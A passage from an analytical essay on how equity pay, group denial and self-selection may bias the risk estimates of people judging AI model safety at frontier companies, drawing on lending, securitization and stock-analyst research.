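Her colleagues affect L. If they accept that a model is dangerous, they will delay or fix it, and the expected loss is small. If they are in denial, they will release it, which makes the truth much more frightening. Suppose s is 0.5, M is 3, and L is 4 when her colleagues are realistic and 10 when they are in denial. With realistic colleagues, her dread is 2, which is less than the harm of denial (M), so she faces the truth. With colleagues in denial, her dread is 5, which is more than M, so she joins them.

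The same people with the same evidence could all end up realistic or all end up in denial, and in either case they would have little reason to change. *Groupthink* calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Denial spreads only when it harms others. If colleagues' overconfidence helped someone, perhaps because they worked harder on a project that was still worth doing, she would find the truth easier to bear and become more realistic.

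Her shares are part of L in this model, since a disaster would also destroy their value. Suppose L is 10 when her colleagues are in denial, and the shares account for 5 of that. Paying her in cash instead cuts L to 5 and her dread to 2.5, so she faces the truth. If the shares account for only 2, her dread falls to 4 and she stays in denial, so cash pay achieves nothing. In the earlier log-odds sums, each influence added a separate amount, but here removing equity can have a large effect or none, depending on whether it brings her dread below a threshold. Changing the pay of a whole team might also succeed where changing one person's pay fails, because each realistic judge makes the truth less frightening for the others.

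The model offers less support for changing only the evaluators' pay. A chief executive's mistakes can ruin an evaluator's future, but an evaluator's mistakes usually affect the chief executive much less. *Groupthink* therefore predicts that subordinates will adopt their leaders' realism or denial. If that is right, evaluators paid in cash could still absorb the optimism of founders who own billions of dollars in shares.

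Bénabou's argument is theoretical and assumes that people can partly choose what to believe, which is hard to test. In slides about the model, Bénabou gives examples of organisations it might describe, including two public agencies whose staff had no shares in their employer. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 blamed NASA's "strong cultural bias and its optimistic organizational thinking". An inspector general found that staff at the US securities regulator had noticed warning signs before the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in 2008 but did not act to limit the risks. These cases are good evidence that an organisation can ignore warnings even when its staff hold no equity in it, but weaker evidence that shared denial is the cause. Investigators who look back after a disaster nearly always find neglected warnings, and the people who neglected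 them may have been frightened, overworked or simply wrong.

### An hour in a role and years in a job

Most of the experimental roles lasted no more than a few hours, while a risk judge may work at the same company for years. Murrie and colleagues think real cases produce more bias than their experiment did. In a passage quoted in *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), they point out that their experts spent only 15 minutes with the lawyer, while real experts may work with one for months. Real experts also choose whom to interview and what to ask, and risk judges have similar freedom in choosing their tests.

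Other differences could make real judges less biased. Moore and colleagues say the most serious limitation of their experiments may be that participants faced no threat of punishment for fraud. A professional can lose her reputation or face a lawsuit, and she usually has longer to think than a student valuing an imaginary company. But Moore and Loewenstein's doubts about distant, uncertain punishment apply especially to mistaken estimates of catastrophic risk.

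The little direct evidence on time suggests that role bias appears quickly and then stays about the same. In the first semester of Spamann's study, students learned their roles five days before the argument. The two sides' predictions differed by 29 points, almost the same as in later semesters, when students had half an hour or less to prepare. Spamann did not assign preparation time at random, and only 51 students argued a side in that semester. However, he cites a study by Eigen and Listokin that found a similar bias in students who had typically spent more than 30 hours on a case. Years of experience made no difference to the bias among the auditors Moore and colleagues studied.

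If this pattern holds at AI companies, hiring new judges who have never owned shares will reduce bias less than the experiments on money suggest. A new judge would avoid the lasting effects of equity, but her role could bias her within her first week. The company would do better to change whom she works for, for example by having her report to an outside body, though the German experiment is only weak evidence that working for a neutral party helps.

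Thirty hours is much shorter than five years, and research on people with long careers has a different weakness. Spamann cites work by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues showing that practising lawyers' predictions favour their own clients. But lawyers have some choice over which side they represent, so they may have had some of that optimism before they took the job.

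## Who takes the job in the first place

A company can end up with over-optimistic judges even if nothing changes their minds after they arrive. People who think a project is too dangerous tend not to join it, so those who do join are, on average, less worried than everyone who could have joined. This process, called selection, can bias a group even if none of its members reasons badly.

Suppose many qualified people study a project whose true risk is 10%, or −2.20 in log-odds. The evidence is hard to interpret, so their estimates form a bell curve in log-odds, centred on the true figure with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of them put the risk between 4% and 23%, and the group as a whole is unbiased.

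If only people with below-average estimates join, their mean is −3.00, which corresponds to 4.8%. If only those more than one standard deviation below the average join, about 16% of the pool, their mean corresponds to 2.4%. The joiners handled the evidence as carefully as everyone else, but their honest errors happened to be underestimates.

The judge in the earlier example, whose hopes and shares had lowered her log-odds by 1.5, also said 2.4%. Nobody could distinguish the two cases from the estimate alone. But the people in this example would have given the same estimates before the company paid them anything, so paying them in cash instead of shares changes neither the 4.8% nor the 2.4%.

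Both problems can occur together. If the joiners' average risk estimate is 4.8% and their shares then lower their log-odds by another 0.5, their estimate will fall to 2.9%. Removing the shares and all of their effect would bring it back to 4.8%, still less than half the true risk.

### Overoptimism without bad reasoning

In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, the economist Eric Van den Steen (2004) showed that this happens whenever people choose between options they disagree about. In his model, people hold different beliefs about the same options but have no general tendency to rate them too highly. Each person picks the option she thinks most likely to succeed. An option can look best because it is good or because she has overrated it, so she is more likely to pick one she has overrated than one she has underrated, and on average she is too optimistic about her choice.

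Suppose two AI companies each carry a 10% risk. A researcher's estimate for each company is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, and she joins the one that looks safer. Three times out of four, at least one company looks like a 5% risk and she joins it. Otherwise both look like 15%. Her average estimate is therefore 7.5% for the company she joins and 12.5% for the one she turns down. The staff of each company will sincerely believe that theirs is the safer one. With four such companies, the average estimate for the one she joins falls to 5.6%.

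Experiments support the basic mechanism. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers were too optimistic about the alternatives they chose. It also found that the excess grew when the alternatives were closer in value, more numerous, or more uncertain in value. Less uncertainty also reduces the bias in the example of the 10% risk, where halving the scatter in people's estimates raises the below-average joiners' figure from 4.8% to 6.9%, closer to the actual risk. Better public evidence about a company's models would therefore reduce selection bias before anyone applied for a job.

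It is less clear that such people should be called rational, because someone who understood the problem could correct for it. A judge who says 2.4%, then learns that five out of six qualified people refused her job because they thought the project too dangerous, has some evidence that her estimate is too low. The people in Van den Steen's model don't make this correction because each thinks her own starting belief is right and the others' are mistaken. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* instead attributes the optimism to statistical naivety. If that is the better explanation, telling judges how many people turned the job down, and why, might help.

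Experience may not correct the error either. *Skill or Luck* (Van den Steen, 2002), an earlier version of the argument, shows that such people credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, which slows their learning. A judge who joined a company because she trusted its safeguards could easily take ten releases without incident as proof that the safeguards work, and dismiss a serious accident as bad luck.

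### Selection in real jobs

The best evidence that optimists choose certain jobs, and don't just become optimistic in them, comes from people who start businesses. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, in *Entrepreneurship*, used a British survey conducted with the same people every year since 1991. Participants said whether they expected to be better or worse off financially in a year's time, and a year later said whether they were. Employees who would later become self-employed were already more optimistic than employees who never would, although their finances turned out much the same. They became even more optimistic once they worked for themselves.

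Dawson and colleagues found that people who went into business had held higher hopes as employees than other employees did, but had similar outcomes. This counts against the explanation that people go into business because their jobs have disappointed them, which would also make their past forecasts look too high. If that were the reason, they would have had worse outcomes than other employees and no higher hopes.

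The optimism also seems to have led some of them to start a business by mistake. *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2018) found that business owners who had been more optimistic than average as employees later earned about 30% less than other owners, after controlling for their earlier pay. Among people who stayed employees, the optimists earned more, so the optimistic owners probably didn't earn less just because they were less able.

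Being optimistic about one's own finances is very different from estimating whether a model could help someone make a virus. The survey also suggests that optimism is a general trait, whereas Van den Steen's argument requires only that people misjudge particular options. This difference matters to a company looking for judges, because a generally optimistic person would probably underrate the danger at any company, while someone who joined Anthropic because she happened to overrate its safeguards might judge OpenAI's models severely.

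Leaders can strengthen the selection. Van den Steen (2005), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, argues that a manager with strong beliefs about the right course attracts employees who share them. Shared beliefs help a company coordinate, so hiring such managers can be good business. They are much less useful in a safety team, whose members are supposed to notice when the leaders are wrong.

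AI companies may not fit this theory well. In the discussion of *Irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*, one commenter was baffled that the heads of the companies talk publicly about human extinction when, as the commenter understood it, most of their staff don't take the idea seriously. Another replied that this was normal, because leaders struggle to make employees believe anything in particular. These are only impressions, but if they are right, many employees joined for the pay or the interesting work and never shared their leaders' views on danger, which would still leave the companies short of people who worry about it.

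Some writers on AI safety encourage worried people not to work at frontier companies. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns engineers against joining these companies even to do safety research, on the grounds that most such research enables or excuses the building of more powerful models. The people most likely to follow this advice are those who already think the danger is high. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* raised this problem, asking whether the companies should fill these jobs with "less capable or less worried people" instead.

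### How the form of pay changes who applies

Paying in cash leaves the figures of 4.8% and 2.4% unchanged only if the same people take the job. Shares are worth more to someone who expects the company to do well. If the job comes with $800,000 a year in shares, roughly Anthropic's average grant, an applicant who expects the price to double before they vest will value them at $1.6 million, and one who expects it to halve will value them at $400,000. Both would value $800,000 in cash equally. Replacing the shares with cash should therefore make the job relatively more attractive to people who doubt the company's prospects.

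Those doubts need not be about safety. A person can think that a company will become very valuable and that its models are very dangerous. But anyone who expects an accident, or a government order to stop, has a reason to value the shares less.

Some experimental evidence suggests that pay schemes sort people by their optimism. In *Incentive Schemes, Sorting and Behavioral Biases of Employees*, Larkin and Leider (2011) paid people to do multiplication problems and let them choose between a steady rate per correct answer and a rate that rose with the number they got right, much as stock options pay off only above a certain price. Highly overconfident people were 45 percentage points more likely to choose the rising rate when it was the wrong choice for them, which cost them 15% of their pay in those rounds. They still made this mistake in the last round, and telling some of them exactly how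 much they had lost did not help.

However, these people were overconfident about their own arithmetic, which is different from being optimistic about an employer. Ordinary shares are also less like the rising rate than options are. They are closer to a scheme in which a group shares its revenue, and the evidence there is weaker. In *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, Dohmen and Falk offered people a choice between fixed pay and one of several variable schemes, and found that different schemes attracted people with different attitudes to risk and different opinions of themselves. But according to Larkin and Leider, people who overestimated their own productivity were more likely to choose the tournament, but not revenue sharing or a simple rate per answer.

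*Does Insurance Make Overconfident*, another laboratory study, found that overconfidence had no detectable effect on whether people chose insurance against losses, but that having the insurance led them to overstate how well they had done compared with others. Cash pay insures a judge against a fall in the share price, so it could conceivably make her overrate her own work.

Options therefore seem likely to attract optimists, but it is less certain that shares do. The effect could still be valuable if it exists. Suppose a company that pays in shares attracts only people whose risk estimates are more than one standard deviation below the average, while cash of equal value would attract everyone below the average. The typical estimate would rise from 2.4% to 4.8% as new judges replaced old ones, even though no individual had changed her mind.

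### Losing expertise

Applicants who expect the share price to rise sharply will see cash of equal value as a pay cut, and some of them will be very good at the job. A company might be tempted to accept losing them, or even to pay its judges less than other staff, hoping to attract people who care more about safety than money.

Research on public services gives reason to doubt that this would work. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf and colleagues (2020) studied a recruitment drive for health workers in Zambia, in which advertisements in some districts stressed career prospects. Those advertisements drew applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the most able of them were no less public-spirited than other applicants, and they got the jobs. They did better work than the recruits from other districts, and child malnutrition in the areas they served fell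 by 25%. An AI company that attracts many applicants with good pay and then selects carefully among them may not have to choose between skill and conscience.

Losing experts could also make the bias worse. Less expert people would probably differ more in their estimates, so joiners with below-average estimates would be further below the average. If the standard deviation in the example were 1.5 instead of 1, these joiners would put the risk at 3.2% instead of 4.8%.

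Discretion can attract experts, as money can. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models a civil service in which expertise takes effort to acquire and is of little use outside the job. Officials who care about policy will make that effort if the legislature gives them enough discretion to act on what they learn, and the prospect of that discretion also draws such people into government. By the same reasoning, an AI company could attract people who care about danger by giving its risk judges real power to delay a release, but it would have to accept that they came with strong opinions.

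### People who join because they are worried

Some people take jobs at AI companies because they think the risk is high and hope to reduce it. Carlsmith, who spoke publicly about the danger before he joined Anthropic, may be one of them. People like him raise the average risk estimate, and they may be especially common among staff who test models and write risk assessments.

Selection effects that pull in opposite directions do not necessarily make the group more moderate. Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that jobs in public agencies tend to attract two extremes, the people the agency most wants and those it least wants. Suppose half of a company's judges come from more than one standard deviation below the average and half from more than one above it. Their mean log-odds corresponds to the right answer, 10%, but the first half typically say 2.4%, the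 second half typically say 34%, and nobody is close to 10%. Whoever assigns a judge to a particular model therefore largely determines the result. The accurate average is little reassurance if the worried half work as testers and the others become executives.

Prendergast also questions whether a judge should be impartial. Officials who care about their work make more effort, and in some agencies a bias against the people they deal with leads to better results. A risk judge who hopes to find fault with the company may run the extra forty-five tests that a contented colleague would skip. The company would need to discount her final estimate, but it would have better evidence than before.

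### Choosing judges

Changing someone's pay can't raise her risk estimate if she took the job because she honestly believed the risk was low. To correct for this selection effect, a company has to consult different people.

In the first example, the average across everyone qualified for the job, including those who turned it down, is 10%. A company could start by asking candidates who decline an offer how dangerous they think its models are, and giving their answers to the board. Asking applicants is less reliable, because people who want the job will guess what the company would like to hear. What they published before applying is harder to tailor.

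Companies could also assess each other's models. In the example with two companies, each company's staff put its own risk at 7.5% and the other's at 12.5%, so averaging the two estimates for either company gives 10%. But rivals would have a financial reason to exaggerate each other's risk, and averaging would not correct for a belief that everyone in the industry shares, since people who think advanced AI is too dangerous for anyone to build will not be working at either company.

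A more thorough remedy is to draw judges by lot from a list of qualified people that the company does not control. If nine judges assess a model independently, and their estimates vary as much as in the first example, about two-thirds of such panels will average between 7% and 13%. The remedy works only if the whole pool is right on average, which nobody can check. People who spend years studying the dangers of AI are presumably self-selected too, toward those who think the risk is high.

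The draw would also fail if too many people refused to serve, because those who refused might again be the ones with the strongest views. A generous cash fee for a few weeks' work, with no shares attached, would help because it would give sceptics and enthusiasts the same reason to accept.

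## Evidence from banking

A loan officer decides whether to approve a loan, and the bank often learns within a year whether the officer was right. Banks and researchers have also changed officers' pay and tracked how their approvals changed. Lending therefore combines professional judges, changes in pay and known outcomes, which the laboratory and courtroom experiments rarely do.

How much a banking study reveals about risk judges depends on whether it measures what people believed, what they reported or what they approved. It also depends on whether people were assigned their financial stake or chose it, since those who chose a stake may already have been optimists.

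### Three ways to pay a loan officer

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, by Cole, Kanz and Klapper, describes an experiment in which just over 200 loan officers from Indian banks judged real applications for small business loans. Half the officers had at least ten years' experience. A lender had already processed the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. In each session an officer read six files: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one from an applicant the lender had rejected.

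Cole and colleagues randomly assigned a pay scheme for each session. The amounts below are in rupees per loan, and 20 rupees was worth about 45 US cents.

| Pay scheme | Approved, borrower repays | Approved, borrower defaults | Application declined | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 72% |
| Penalty for defaults | 50 | −100 | 0 | 69% |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 84% |

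Under the baseline scheme, an officer who cared only about money would approve any loan with a better than even chance of repayment. Under the penalty scheme, the chance would have to be better than two in three, and under the volume bonus, the officer would approve everything. Real officers on the volume bonus still turned down about one application in six, giving up 20 rupees each time. Cole and colleagues think the officers cared about their careers or reputations.

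After adjusting for differences between officers and sessions, the volume bonus raised approvals by about 8 percentage points. Approvals rose by 7 to 9 points for borrowers who had repaid and by 5 to 8 points for those who had defaulted. The officers seem to have lowered their standards for all borrowers.

It is less clear whether the bonus changed the officers' beliefs. Officers also rated each applicant's credit quality from 0 to 100. The ratings did not affect their pay, and the researchers reminded them that the staff running the sessions never reviewed the ratings. In one comparison, officers on the volume bonus gave ratings about two points (0.145 standard deviations) higher than officers on the baseline scheme. Cole and colleagues conclude that the bonus distorted the officers' perception of risk. They suggest this may be because the officers looked less hard for problems, avoided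 giving a low rating to a loan they were about to approve, or persuaded themselves that the loans were good.

A stricter comparison casts doubt on that conclusion. Officers took part in up to 15 sessions, so the researchers could compare the same officer's ratings under different schemes while adjusting for which loans the officer saw. In this comparison, the increase in ratings shrank to 0.006 standard deviations, or a tenth of a point, and the margin of error rules out a rise of more than about 1.3 points. Approvals still rose by 7.9 points. On this evidence, the bonus led officers to approve more loans without making them think better of the applicants.

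If money has the same effects at AI companies, paying in cash would do more to debias the executives who approve releases than the evaluators who estimate the danger. But the officers' ratings had no consequences, so an officer who wanted the bonus had no need to change them. An evaluator's estimate can delay a release, which gives her a reason to lower it. Officers may also have felt little need to justify themselves over 45 cents. None of the three schemes was a flat salary, so the experiment does not show how officers would have behaved with no financial stake in their decisions.

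The penalty scheme made officers more careful. When opening each extra section of a file cost 3 rupees, officers on this scheme opened about one more section than officers on the baseline scheme. They were 11 percentage points less likely to approve loans that had defaulted, although in the stricter comparison the difference was 6 points, which could be due to chance. The bank would have earned about $150 to $175 more on each loan they approved.

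Rewards for accuracy mostly failed to reduce bias in the laboratory, but they helped some people who could get better evidence by working harder, as these officers could. However, the extra effort disappeared when Cole and colleagues delayed the payments by three months. A reward for correctly estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe might not be paid for years, so it would probably have even less effect.

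One argument for letting risk judges keep shares is that a judge with shares loses money if a model she approved causes a disaster. In some sessions of the experiment, officers on the penalty scheme started with 200 rupees that they could lose by approving bad loans, which Cole and colleagues compare to owning equity in the loan. This stake made officers slightly more careful and lowered approvals by about 3 percentage points, but neither change was statistically significant. Company shares would probably deter less, because a judge may be able to sell them before the harm appears.

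Effort varied more between officers than between pay schemes. Under the baseline scheme, an officer at the 75th percentile for effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th. Switching from the baseline to the penalty scheme raised the number of sections opened by 23%. Officers who scored higher on a test of optimism gave loans higher ratings, but they did not respond more strongly to changes in pay. This supports choosing risk judges carefully as well as changing how they are paid, though only 64 officers took the optimism test.

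### From a salary to a bonus

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied a change in pay at one of the largest US commercial banks. In January 2005 the bank moved about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to 80% of that salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus formula depended on how much they lent, and the rest on the number of loans and the speed of their decisions.

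The officers did not choose their group. The bank kept its personnel records on two computer systems left over from a merger, and it introduced the bonus for officers whose records were on the system that was easier to change. The two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans the year before, although officers were not randomly assigned to them. Agarwal and Ben-David had records of more than 30,000 applications handled by over 130 officers in 2004 and 2005.

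The bank hoped the bonus would encourage officers to find new customers, but the number and quality of applications barely changed. Officers instead approved more of the applications they received. They made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. In 17% of cases they lent more than the customer had asked for, compared with about 3.5% among officers on a salary. These changes appeared as soon as the scheme began and did not fade during the year.

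After adjusting for other differences, the share of loans that defaulted within a year rose from 4.3% to 5.5%. If the loans the bank would have made anyway defaulted at the usual rate, about 9% of the extra loans defaulted, more than twice that rate. This figure is rough because lending people more than they had asked for also caused some of the defaults.

The most worrying result for a company that relies on risk judges is that the officers' own risk ratings stopped predicting defaults when the bonus began. Each officer interviewed applicants, studied their finances and rated them from 1 to 10. The average rating did not change with the bonus. But borrowers with worse ratings defaulted more often only when their officer was on a salary. Officers on the bonus also gave more weight to outside credit scores when deciding whom to approve. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that these officers overlooked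 unfavourable information that doesn't appear in a credit score. The records do not show whether they failed to look for it, failed to recognise it, or noticed it and left it out.

An AI company could miss a problem like this if it compared only its evaluators' average risk estimates before and after a change in pay. The average might stay at 10% even though evaluators no longer gave higher estimates to more dangerous models. To check, the company could occasionally give them a model in which it had planted a danger and see whether their estimates rose.

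The bank changed the officers' role as well as their pay, because it now expected those on the bonus to be salespeople. Some of the effect could therefore come from the role, as it did for the agents on a flat fee in Moore and colleagues' experiments. The bonus also rewarded officers for each loan they made, while the value of a risk judge's shares depends on how the whole company does, so a routine approval hardly affects it. The officers' position is closer to that of a judge deciding on a flagship model whose delay would cost shareholders billions of dollars.

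The bank had also added a stake, whereas the proposal for risk judges is to remove one. It did remove the bonus a year later, in early 2006, and put everyone back on a fixed salary. Its risk-management division, which had been checking the scheme every month, had warned that defaults were higher than expected. If the officers had soon become as cautious as before, that would have been excellent evidence for paying risk judges in cash. But they might have stayed lenient, like the advisers who kept giving biased advice after their bonus ended. Agarwal and Ben-David could not tell which happened because they had no applications from 2006.

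### Bankers who bought houses

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, a business called securitization. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known the housing market was about to collapse but kept selling because their bonuses depended on it. If so, their beliefs were accurate, and their bonuses distorted only their reports and decisions. We would then expect them to have been careful with their own money.

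*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) checked this by studying the homes that mid-level securitization managers bought and sold in 2004–2006. On average, the managers neither sold before prices fell nor avoided buying, and some groups were especially aggressive in putting more money into housing. In a passage Kling quotes in *Knowledge vs. Incentives*, the researchers add that the managers bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones. Better financing terms did not explain this behavior, which was more pronounced in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York.

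The managers risked their own money when they bought houses, so their purchases are better evidence of what they believed than anything they wrote for investors. The evidence is still imperfect. A well-paid manager may want a beach house enough to ignore doubts about its price. A manager could also know that a particular bundle of mortgages was bad without expecting house prices to fall across the country. And a minority could have seen the crash coming without changing the average much.

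In a 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues found little evidence that the managers were more cautious or better at timing the market than people with no special knowledge of housing. Real estate lawyers, who knew the property market but worked outside securitization, did better than the managers. This might mean that experts judge a market more clearly from outside the business. But the lawyers presumably also earned more when property boomed, so their better results are weak evidence that lacking a financial stake helped them.

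These results make deliberate deception look less likely, but they do not rule out that bonuses biased managers' judgment. In Mayraz's model of wishful thinking, a manager whose income depends on rising house prices sincerely expects them to rise, and buys a house because of that belief. Managers may also have been optimistic about housing before they chose the job, or have picked up their optimism from colleagues. They were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so the data cannot separate these causes. Cheng and colleagues conclude only that an incentive-based explanation of the crisis must also account for beliefs.

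The study suggests that a company should not treat sincerity as a sign of accuracy. If risk judges at Anthropic keep their shares once they are free to sell them, outsiders could take it as proof that the judges sincerely believe the company's models are safe. The securitization managers passed a similar test of sincerity and were still wrong. The test would also be weaker for AI, because a judge who privately expected a catastrophe that would kill her might keep her shares anyway, since selling them would not protect her.

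### New judges on the same pay

Banks also replace the person judging a loan without changing the pay that goes with the job, so any improvement that follows must come from something other than pay. One possibility is that people find it hard to admit that a loan they approved has gone bad. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, the tendency to stick with an investment despite clear evidence that it is failing.

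*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) tested this idea by following banks over time and comparing changes in senior management with how the banks treated problem loans. If executives were protecting their own past decisions, their successors should have been more willing to recognise bad loans and write them off. Doering (2018) counts the study among those showing that people keep investing time and effort in poor performers, apparently because they feel personally responsible for them.

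The study covers what banks reported and did about their loans, so it does not show whether the old executives privately believed the loans would recover. New executives also have selfish reasons to write off bad loans in their first year, because their predecessors get the blame and later profits look better. The old and new executives' financial incentives may therefore have differed in practice even if their contracts did not. A bank may also have replaced its executives because its loans were going bad, in which case write-offs would have increased whoever took over. Still, the result fits the prediction that long-serving risk judges will go on defending their past approvals after they switch to cash pay.

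Loan officers may report more honestly even before a successor takes over. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, used a commercial bank's internal reports to study a policy of regularly reassigning borrowers to different loan officers. They found that officers left out bad news about a borrower if it reflected poorly on their own ability. When officers expected to hand a borrower over, their reports became more accurate and included more bad news about the borrower's chances of repaying.

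Hertzberg and colleagues explain this by officers' concern for their careers. Reporting a problem yourself is embarrassing, but it does less damage than having your successor discover it. The bank's decisions also improved in one respect: according to the 2010 version of the paper, lending became more sensitive to what officers wrote.

The officers began reporting more frankly while they were still in charge, so at least some of them must have known about the problems all along, or been able to find them easily. Their beliefs were more accurate than their reports. A company could correct that kind of bias without changing anyone's beliefs or pay. An evaluator who privately put the risk at 10% and wrote 3% might write 10% if she knew a colleague would repeat her assessment next month.

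But the threat works only if the colleague could find out that she was wrong. *Costs of Job Rotation*, a study of bank loans, argues that when important information is soft, meaning that nobody else can verify it, the bank can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan. Officers then have less reason to work hard, and rotation can make lending worse. Evidence about AI risk is often soft too, since two honest evaluators can read the same virus transcript differently. A company that rotates its evaluators should therefore at least keep the raw results of every test, including those the first evaluator dismissed as flukes.

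### Analysts who own the shares they rate

The studies of lenders concern bonuses, salaries and careers. Research on stock analysts tests the effect of share ownership more directly, because some analysts own shares in the companies they rate. Analysts at banks and brokerage firms publish recommendations to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, along with a target price they expect the shares to reach.

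Chan, Lin and colleagues (2018) collected evidence on stock analysts by hand for *Analysts’ stock ownership and stock recommendations*. Their sample covered research reports from 74 firms between 2003 and 2012 (freewritings.law, 2018). Analysts who owned shares in a company they covered set more optimistic target prices than other analysts, as critics of equity would expect. But they also put more effort into covering the company, and their recommendations were more informative.

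Supporters of letting risk judges keep their shares could cite the second finding, because it resembles their argument that people should take a judge more seriously if she has money at stake. But an analyst usually chooses to buy her shares, which suggests she thinks they are worth buying. A risk judge receives hers as pay, like everyone else in the company, so owning them reveals much less about her opinion. The closest equivalent to the analyst would be a judge who took her pay in cash and then spent it on the company's shares.

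The effect of owning shares is also hard to isolate, because the analysts chose to own them. According to freewritings.law, owners had more experience than other analysts and forecast more often and more accurately. They may have written more informative recommendations because they were better analysts. An analyst who is already optimistic about a company is more likely to buy its shares, so optimism could have led to ownership rather than the reverse.

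Chan and colleagues also report that 56% of the owners sold the last of their shares while still advising clients to buy, which raises doubts about their honesty. Bradley (2018), in *Discussion of "analyst stock ownership and stock recommendations"*, notes that the rules prohibit analysts from trading against their own recommendations. The securitization managers invested in line with their reports, but many of these analysts seem to have done the opposite. If they no longer believed the shares were worth buying, the bias was only in what they reported, not in what they believed.

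Analysts may have sold for more innocent reasons, such as needing the money for a house. Share ownership among analysts also fell during the period, perhaps because investment banks were starting to forbid it. An analyst whose employer introduced a ban might have had to sell her shares regardless of what she thought of them. Such bans resemble the proposal for risk judges because they remove the shares but leave the analyst in the same job. Comparing each analyst's target prices before and after a ban would be far more informative than comparing owners with non-owners, particularly if the employer banned ownership for everyone at once.

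### Research firms without investment banking

Analysts at investment banks have a conflict of interest because optimistic research can help their bank win underwriting, the business of selling companies' new shares. Independent research firms do not have this conflict, so if it biases analysts, the independent firms should give better advice.

*Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) found that independent firms gave better buy recommendations than investment banks, but worse hold and sell recommendations. Between January 1996 and June 2003, the shares that independent firms recommended buying outperformed those that banks recommended buying by 0.031 percentage points a day, or almost 8 percentage points a year. The shares that banks rated hold or sell did worse than those that independent firms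 rated hold or sell, by 4.5 percentage points a year according to the University of Michigan's *Buying stocks?* and 4 points according to UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says*.

Like the shareholding judge in the earlier invented example, an analyst who risks losing business by criticising a company may do so only when the evidence is strong. If so, the analyst's criticism deserves more attention than it otherwise would, and praise deserves less. Likewise, outsiders should take a shareholding risk judge's warning that a model is dangerous very seriously, but should discount her assurance that one is safe, which is what an AI company nearly always relies on when it releases a model.

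According to the University of Michigan account, the banks' buy recommendations did worst after the NASDAQ, a US stock index with many technology companies, peaked in 2000. This would make sense if bank analysts were slow to downgrade stocks when prospects worsened. The timing also means that the conflict of interest did much less visible harm while prices were rising.

*Which types of analyst firms are more optimistic?* (Cowen, Groysberg and Healy, 2006) seems to contradict this. Analysts at firms that paid for research through underwriting and trading made less optimistic forecasts and recommendations than analysts at brokerage houses that did no underwriting. Analysts at the largest underwriters were particularly restrained.

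The two results can both be true, because Barber and colleagues measured how well recommendations turned out, while Cowen and colleagues measured how optimistic analysts were. An analyst can be more optimistic than a rival and still recommend better stocks. The studies also compared different groups of firms. A brokerage house has no underwriting clients to please, but it earns a commission when its customers trade. Anyone with money can act on advice to buy, but mainly existing shareholders can act on advice to sell, so brokers have their own reason to be optimistic. The largest underwriters may also have had more valuable reputations to protect.

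The brokerage houses show that removing one financial stake can leave another in place. An outside tester without equity, for example, might still hope for future contracts. A better remedy may be to have judges work for the people who would be harmed by a mistake. *The Stock Selection and Performance of Buy-Side Analysts* compares recommendations from analysts at banks and brokers with those from analysts inside a large investment firm, which used the advice to manage money. The firm's own analysts were less optimistic, as one would expect if they had fewer conflicts of interest. But it was only one firm, and the analysts in all of these studies had some choice over where they worked, so optimists may have preferred the banks and brokers.

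### What changes without defaults

Lenders, like AI risk judges, must interpret incomplete evidence about a harm that may never happen, often while their employer hopes for approval. The biggest difference is that lenders learn from their mistakes quickly. At the lender whose files Cole and colleagues used, more than 90% of defaults came in the first five months of a loan. The US bank took about a year to discover that its bonus scheme was failing.

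A bank can measure how pay affects defaults because it makes thousands of loans. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in defaults from 4.2% to 5.2%, it needs about 7,000 loans under each pay scheme. No AI company will release that many frontier models, so counting accidents would not show whether a change in pay had made its judges slightly worse. If the first sign were a catastrophe, the company would learn of the problem too late to prevent the harm.

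Defaults also give bankers a personal reason for caution. *Credit and Punishment* (Gao, Kleiner and Pacelli, 2017) followed nearly 1,500 bankers at major banks between 1994 and 2014 and found that they were more likely to leave their bank after a borrower in their portfolio defaulted, went bankrupt or had its credit rating cut. The New England bank's longest-serving officers, who probably worried least about their careers, responded most strongly to its bonus. Their approval rates rose 2.5 percentage points more than those of newer colleagues, and the loans they approved were 5% larger. At an AI company, career concerns may instead discourage caution, as they seem to have done for stock analysts.

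The banking studies are better evidence that financial stakes can distort professional decisions than of how much such stakes distort estimates of AI risk. Bonuses biased loan officers even though their mistakes soon came to light. Risk judges lack that feedback and have large shareholdings, so equity might bias them more. But it might also bias them less, because a loan officer on a volume bonus earns money from every approval and suffers little if a borrower defaults, whereas a risk judge gains from most approvals only indirectly and could die in a catastrophe.

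Even in lending, past experience stopped being useful when the loans changed. Agarwal and Ben-David built a statistical model from the New England bank's 2004 loans and used it to predict defaults the following year. It worked for loans of normal size but not for the unusually large loans that officers made while on the bonus, because the bank had little experience of lending so much to such borrowers. A risk judge has the same difficulty whenever a new AI model can do things that no earlier one could.

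## Evidence from medicine

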